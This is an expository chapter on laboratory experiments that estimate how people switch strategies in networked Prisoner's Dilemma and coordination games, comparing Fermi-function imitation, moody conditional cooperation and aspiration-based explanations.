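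## What experiments with people show about switching

Instead of assuming an update function, researchers can estimate one by letting people play the same games for money and recording when they switch.

### How to estimate an update function

For each round, researchers record every player's action and payoff, the neighbours' actions and payoffs that the player could see, and whether the player switched in the next round. They must then guess which payoff comparison, Δ, mattered to the player. Most use the payoff of the most successful neighbour who played the other strategy, minus the player's own payoff. The share of players who switched at each value of Δ is a rough update function, and a smooth curve fitted to these points gives the function's height and slope at Δ = 0.

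The smooth curve is usually the shifted Fermi function, 1/(1 + exp(s − βΔ)), which is the function used in logistic regression. The plain Fermi function has s = 0, so fitting it assumes an intercept of one half. Estimates from different curves can be compared using Rβ, but not β alone.

### Four hundred students on small lattices

The best-known estimate comes from *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010). The experiment placed 400 biology students from three German universities in 25 groups of 16. Each student had four neighbours on a 4 × 4 lattice with joined edges. In each of 25 rounds, students chose one action to play against all four neighbours, then saw their neighbours' actions and payoffs. The payoffs per neighbour were a = 0.30, b = 0, c = 0.40 and d = 0.10 euros. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the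 other 10. Later work calls this the Plön experiment, after the town where the organisers worked.

The groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions to keep or change an action. In 1,445 of them, all four neighbours had done the same as the player, so the player had no different action to copy. Defectors still switched in 25% of these cases (1,400 decisions), and cooperators in 28% (45 decisions). Models of imitation usually treat such spontaneous changes as rare. Across all decisions, copying the best neighbour failed to explain 38% of choices at first, and the fitted share fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% at the end.

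For the remaining 4,315 decisions, Traulsen and colleagues fitted the plain Fermi function and found β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro. At that value, a neighbour who is 1 euro ahead has a 77% chance of being copied, and one who is 10 cents ahead has a 53% chance. When they used the average payoff of neighbours with the other strategy instead of the highest, β was 1.15 ± 0.23. The choice of role model therefore makes almost no difference to the fit, although it matters a lot in simulations.

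We can compare this with the simulations by measuring payoffs in units of what one more cooperating neighbour adds, which is 0.30 euros here and 1 point for a cooperator in the standard lattice game. In this unit, β is 0.36 and K is 2.8, or 28 times the 0.1 that many simulations use. Traulsen and colleagues still consider β too high for weak-selection results to apply in every case.

Separate fits with free intercepts gave β = 0.67 ± 0.28 and an intercept of 0.53 for cooperators, and β = 0.99 ± 0.23 and an intercept of 0.31 for defectors. Oddly, both slopes are below the 1.20 of the combined fit.

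A cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earns 0.3k euros and a defector earns 0.4 + 0.3k. When a cooperator looks at a defecting neighbour, the neighbour's payoff minus the cooperator's own is between −0.2 and 1.6 euros, in steps of 0.3. When a defector looks at a cooperating neighbour, the difference runs from 0.2 down to −1.6 in the same steps. In these comparisons, no cooperator ever faced the same difference as a defector, and nobody faced a difference of zero.

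The right half of the combined curve describes almost only cooperators, and the left half almost only defectors. If cooperators switch more readily for any reason, the combined curve gets steeper. In the separate fits, 29% of defectors switch at −0.1 euros and 54% of cooperators at +0.1. The combined Fermi function rises only from 47% to 53% over the same range, because its intercept is fixed.

Lowering the cost of cooperating from 10 to 7.5 cents per neighbour, with the same benefit, would have helped, because both kinds of player would then have faced differences of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 euros.

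The intercept is also uncertain because Traulsen and colleagues' summary formula adds spontaneous switching to the fitted curves while using the same values of β and s. This raises the defectors' intercept from 0.31 to 0.48 and lowers their Rβ from 0.68 to 0.33 per euro, since switching that ignores payoffs raises the curve without making it steeper. But the fitted curves appear to include spontaneous switching already, so the lower intercept is probably correct.

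Cooperation began at about 70% and declined at much the same rate whether or not neighbours were fixed. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the decline in simulations where players copied the best neighbour or chose at random, with the fitted rate of random choice. Helbing and Yu replied in *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010) that exploration prevents cooperation between neighbours over the time spans an experiment can cover, which leaves open what happens over longer ones.

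### Neighbours' actions and a player's own last move

Larger experiments soon cast doubt on the idea that players compare payoffs at all. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, placed 169 volunteers in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a game in Zaragoza with 1,229 players, 625 on a lattice and 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16.

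| | Plön | Madrid | Zaragoza (lattice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players with fixed neighbours | 240 in 15 groups | 169 in one group | 625 in one group |
| Neighbours per player | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Rounds with fixed neighbours | 25 | 47, later 58 more | 51 |
| Payoffs a, b, c, d | 3, 0, 4, 1 | 7, 0, 10, 0 | 7, 0, 10, 0 |
| Cooperation, start to end | 70% to about 15% | over 50% to about 20% | 60% to about 30% |

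In the Madrid experiment, more than 70% of actions matched the previous action of the most successful player nearby. Many of these matches could have happened by chance, because players had only two actions to choose from. To test this, Grujić and colleagues assigned each player's recorded sequence of actions to a random position on the lattice, so that nobody could have copied their new neighbours. The share of matches stayed about the same. In questionnaires after the game, no one claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

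The same test on the Plön data gave a slightly different answer. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, found a small but statistically significant excess of imitation over chance. They explain that the raw share of apparent imitation is so high because defection is almost always the most successful action in a neighbourhood, so anyone who defects seems to be imitating the best.

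A player's own last action and the number of neighbours who had cooperated predicted behaviour in Madrid much better. Players who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Players who had defected either ignored their neighbours' cooperation or became slightly less cooperative as it increased. Grujić and colleagues called this moody conditional cooperation, where the "mood" is the player's own last action. In the first part of the experiment, they counted 125 of the 169 players as conditional cooperators. Another 41 always or mostly defected, and three always or mostly cooperated.

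It is less clear why people behave like this. The Madrid players reacted very differently to neighbours who changed every round than to fixed ones. Grujić and colleagues take this as a sign of reciprocity, since there is no point in rewarding people one won't meet again. In Plön, however, players reacted in much the same way to fixed and changing neighbours. One difference between the experiments is that the Madrid players had already played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, while the Plön groups had no experience.

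Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern in Zaragoza. Players could see their neighbours' payoffs on the screen, but the largest payoff difference in their neighbourhood did not predict their next action. Cooperation was also practically the same on the lattice as on the irregular network. Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012) had predicted this in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, using a simulated mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators.

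The irregular network was not a full test of the earlier simulations, though, because the Zaragoza players saw payoffs per neighbour. In the simulations, hubs helped cooperation mainly when players compared total payoffs.

The most direct challenge to the Fermi fit came from *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, 2014), whose team included Traulsen and others from the Plön group. They reanalysed all three lattice experiments and found that only the Plön data fitted a Fermi function well. When they split these data by the number of cooperating neighbours, switching no longer depended on the payoff difference within any of the five groups. They then simulated moody conditional cooperators, who ignore payoffs. Plotting these players' switching against payoff differences gave a Fermi-like curve that agreed with most of the experimental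 points. Simulated players with the fitted Fermi rule did not behave like moody conditional cooperators.

The simulations are strong evidence that a Fermi-shaped curve can appear without any payoff comparison, but the split by number of cooperating neighbours is weaker evidence that payoffs do not matter. Once that number is fixed, only the best neighbour's payoff varies, by at most 0.90 euros. For a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour, the fitted curve predicts that switching rises from 59% to 73% across the possible payoffs. The 1,524 decisions by cooperators are spread over 16 combinations of neighbourhood and payoff, or about 95 each, so the 99% margin of error is about 12 points. An effect as large as the one Traulsen and colleagues estimated could easily be missed.

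### Showing and hiding the neighbours' payoffs

Withholding payoff information from some people is a better way to find out whether people use it. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, did this with 144 participants in Brussels, mostly students. They played 50 rounds in groups of 16 on the same kind of lattice as in Plön. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' actions and payoffs, while players in the other four saw only the actions. The payoffs were 5, 0, 6 and 1 points.

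The researchers fitted a logistic regression with a free intercept to both treatments. In both, the intercept corresponded to a switching probability of 0.29 at equal payoffs, but β was 0.026 per point when payoffs were hidden and 0.064 when they were shown. A player who trailed a neighbour by 20 points switched with probability 0.41 when payoffs were hidden and 0.60 when they were shown. For a player who was 20 points ahead, the probabilities were 0.20 and 0.10. Seeing payoffs therefore makes people more responsive to them, which contradicts the conclusion that payoffs are irrelevant.

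In the table below, one unit of payoff is again the amount a player gains from one more cooperating neighbour, which is 0.30 euros in Plön and 5 points in Brussels.

| Fit | Intercept g(0) | β | Rβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plön, plain Fermi function | 0.50 (assumed) | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Plön, cooperators only | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Plön, defectors only | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Brussels, payoffs shown | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
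| Brussels, payoffs hidden | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The players in the hidden-payoff row could not see what their neighbours earned, yet their switching still rises with the payoff difference. About 40% of the slope in the other treatment would therefore appear even if players could not see the payoffs. This is likely for the same reason that the combined Plön curve was too steep. Cooperators switch more than defectors, and with the Brussels payoffs, too, almost all positive differences belong to cooperators and almost all negative ones to defectors. Only the increase in β, about 0.19 in the units of the table, can be due to seeing the payoffs.

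Even this increase is less certain than its p-value suggests, because Grujić and Lenaerts treat each decision as a separate data point. The decisions come from 144 people in nine groups, and people in the same group influence each other. Grujić and Lenaerts also point out that players may have reacted emotionally to being behind, without intending to copy the more successful neighbour.

Players showed moody conditional cooperation in both treatments. In a linear fit, having cooperated in the last round raised a player's probability of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by about 3 points. A player's own last move therefore had a larger effect than the actions of all four neighbours combined.

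Grujić and Lenaerts report that in an earlier experiment, Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) showed some players each neighbour's payoff and others only the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and found no difference between the two groups. This is compatible with the Brussels result, since both groups could compare payoffs. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) found that people in a market game without a network imitated more successful competitors, and did so more often when the payoff difference was larger.

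The Brussels experiment also addressed the objection that earlier games rewarded cooperation too little. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, more than the number of neighbours. Under one published criterion, 45% to 60% of players should have cooperated, but cooperation fell from 50% to about 30% within ten rounds. This may be partly because the group was small. For 16 players with four neighbours each, the exact weak-selection threshold for the benefit-to-cost ratio under death-birth updating is 7 rather than 4, so a ratio of 5 would have been too low even if players had followed that rule.

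### Different people and different games

A single fitted curve also hides differences between people. Lucas Molleman, Pieter van den Berg and Franz Weissing reported in 2014 that some people consistently look at how successful their peers are, while others look only at what their peers do. In a second experiment, published in 2015, they grouped players by this preference and found that groups who looked at success cooperated considerably less in a social dilemma than groups who looked at what was common. A mixture of curves can change which strategy wins among imitators on a network, so an average slope and intercept would not be enough to predict the outcome.

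How people switch also depends on the game. Michael Mäs and Heinrich Nax (2016) found that, in coordination games on networks, 96% of decisions were best responses to what the neighbours had just done. The other 4% were errors, which were less frequent when they lost the player more, as the logit rule assumes. Wooyoung Lim and Philip Neary (2016) also found that most players in a large coordination game chose best responses. But the frequency of their players' errors depended on the payoff of the best response and not on the payoff of the error. No function of the payoff difference alone has this property, so the result counts against the logit rule and Fermi-type curves in general.

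In both coordination games, players compared their own options with each other rather than comparing their payoffs with other people's. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, a recent experiment on people who play several games at once, similarly uses a model of introspection dynamics, in which a player compares the current strategy's payoff with what another strategy would have earned. The model uses introspection rather than copying because a strategy that works well for one player may not work for another who has different partners.

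### Do people switch because they are dissatisfied?

An aspiration rule would explain much of moody conditional cooperation. Players with more cooperating neighbours earn more, are more satisfied and keep their current action, whether that is cooperating or defecting. The rule also allows players to switch to an action that none of their neighbours uses. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggested aspiration in 2018 as a candidate for how people switch, while noting that it needed testing. The rule that Lim and Wittek proposed in response to such experiments, under which satisfied players defect, fits less well because it makes cooperators more likely to defect when more of their neighbours cooperate, and the experiments found the opposite.

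*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) traces moody conditional cooperation to reinforcement learning, in which people repeat actions that paid off. In 2016, Takahiro Ezaki and colleagues simulated players who reinforced any action whose payoff exceeded a fixed aspiration level. These players reproduced both conditional cooperation and its moody form, although they had no information about what others did.

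The lattice experiments cannot show whether players react to their neighbours' actions or to their own payoffs. For a given action, the number of cooperating neighbours determines a player's payoff exactly, so both reactions lead to the same switching rates. In Plön, for example, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours always earned 0.90 euros.

We can still test the simplest aspiration rule, in which cooperators and defectors share one aspiration level and one curve. In Plön, a defector among four defectors earned 0.40 euros and a cooperator among four cooperators earned 1.20, so under this rule the defector should have been more likely to switch. At a β of 1 per euro, the 25% switching rate observed for defectors would imply 13% for cooperators, but the observed rate was 28 ± 7%. This is evidence against the rule, but it isn't strong, because there were only 45 such cases among cooperators,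 probably most of them in the early rounds, when players experimented more. Cooperators may also have had higher aspirations than defectors, which would change the prediction.

Zhou and colleagues recommended in 2021 that researchers vary what players can see, or track what information they ask for. Hiding neighbours' payoffs, as in Brussels, prevents players from comparing payoffs directly, but they still know their own payoff and their neighbours' actions. To isolate aspiration, an experiment would have to change players' own payoffs without changing what their neighbours do, for example by adding the same bonus to every payoff. This would not affect Fermi imitators or conditional cooperators, but aspiring players would switch less.

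### How much of the curve the data can show

Even if people did compare payoffs, these experiments would reveal little about the shape of the curve away from zero. The largest payoff difference in Plön was 1.60 euros, which with β = 1.20 gives u = 1.9. At that value, the Fermi function gives a switching probability of 0.872, and the error-function curve with the same slope and intercept gives 0.886. Researchers would need about 2,500 decisions at that one payoff difference for this gap to equal two standard errors. The Plön experiment had 4,315 usable decisions spread over 14 differences, and extreme differences require unusual neighbourhoods, such as a lone cooperator next to a defector with four cooperating neighbours. The differences between curves that matter under strong selection occur at even larger values of u.

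Grujić and colleagues point out that the original Fermi rule, with a randomly chosen role model, is hard to check because the researcher sees only whether players switch, not whom they compared themselves with. Two players in identical situations may look at different neighbours. Observing more decisions would make the estimates more precise but would not identify the role model.

Very different models can also fit the same decisions. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes the Zaragoza players as balancing self-interest against following others, and fits this model to the same data that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues explained by moody conditional cooperation. Fitting existing data is therefore weak evidence for a model's account of why people switch. A model would have stronger support if it predicted how switching changes when the payoffs or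 the information on the screen change.
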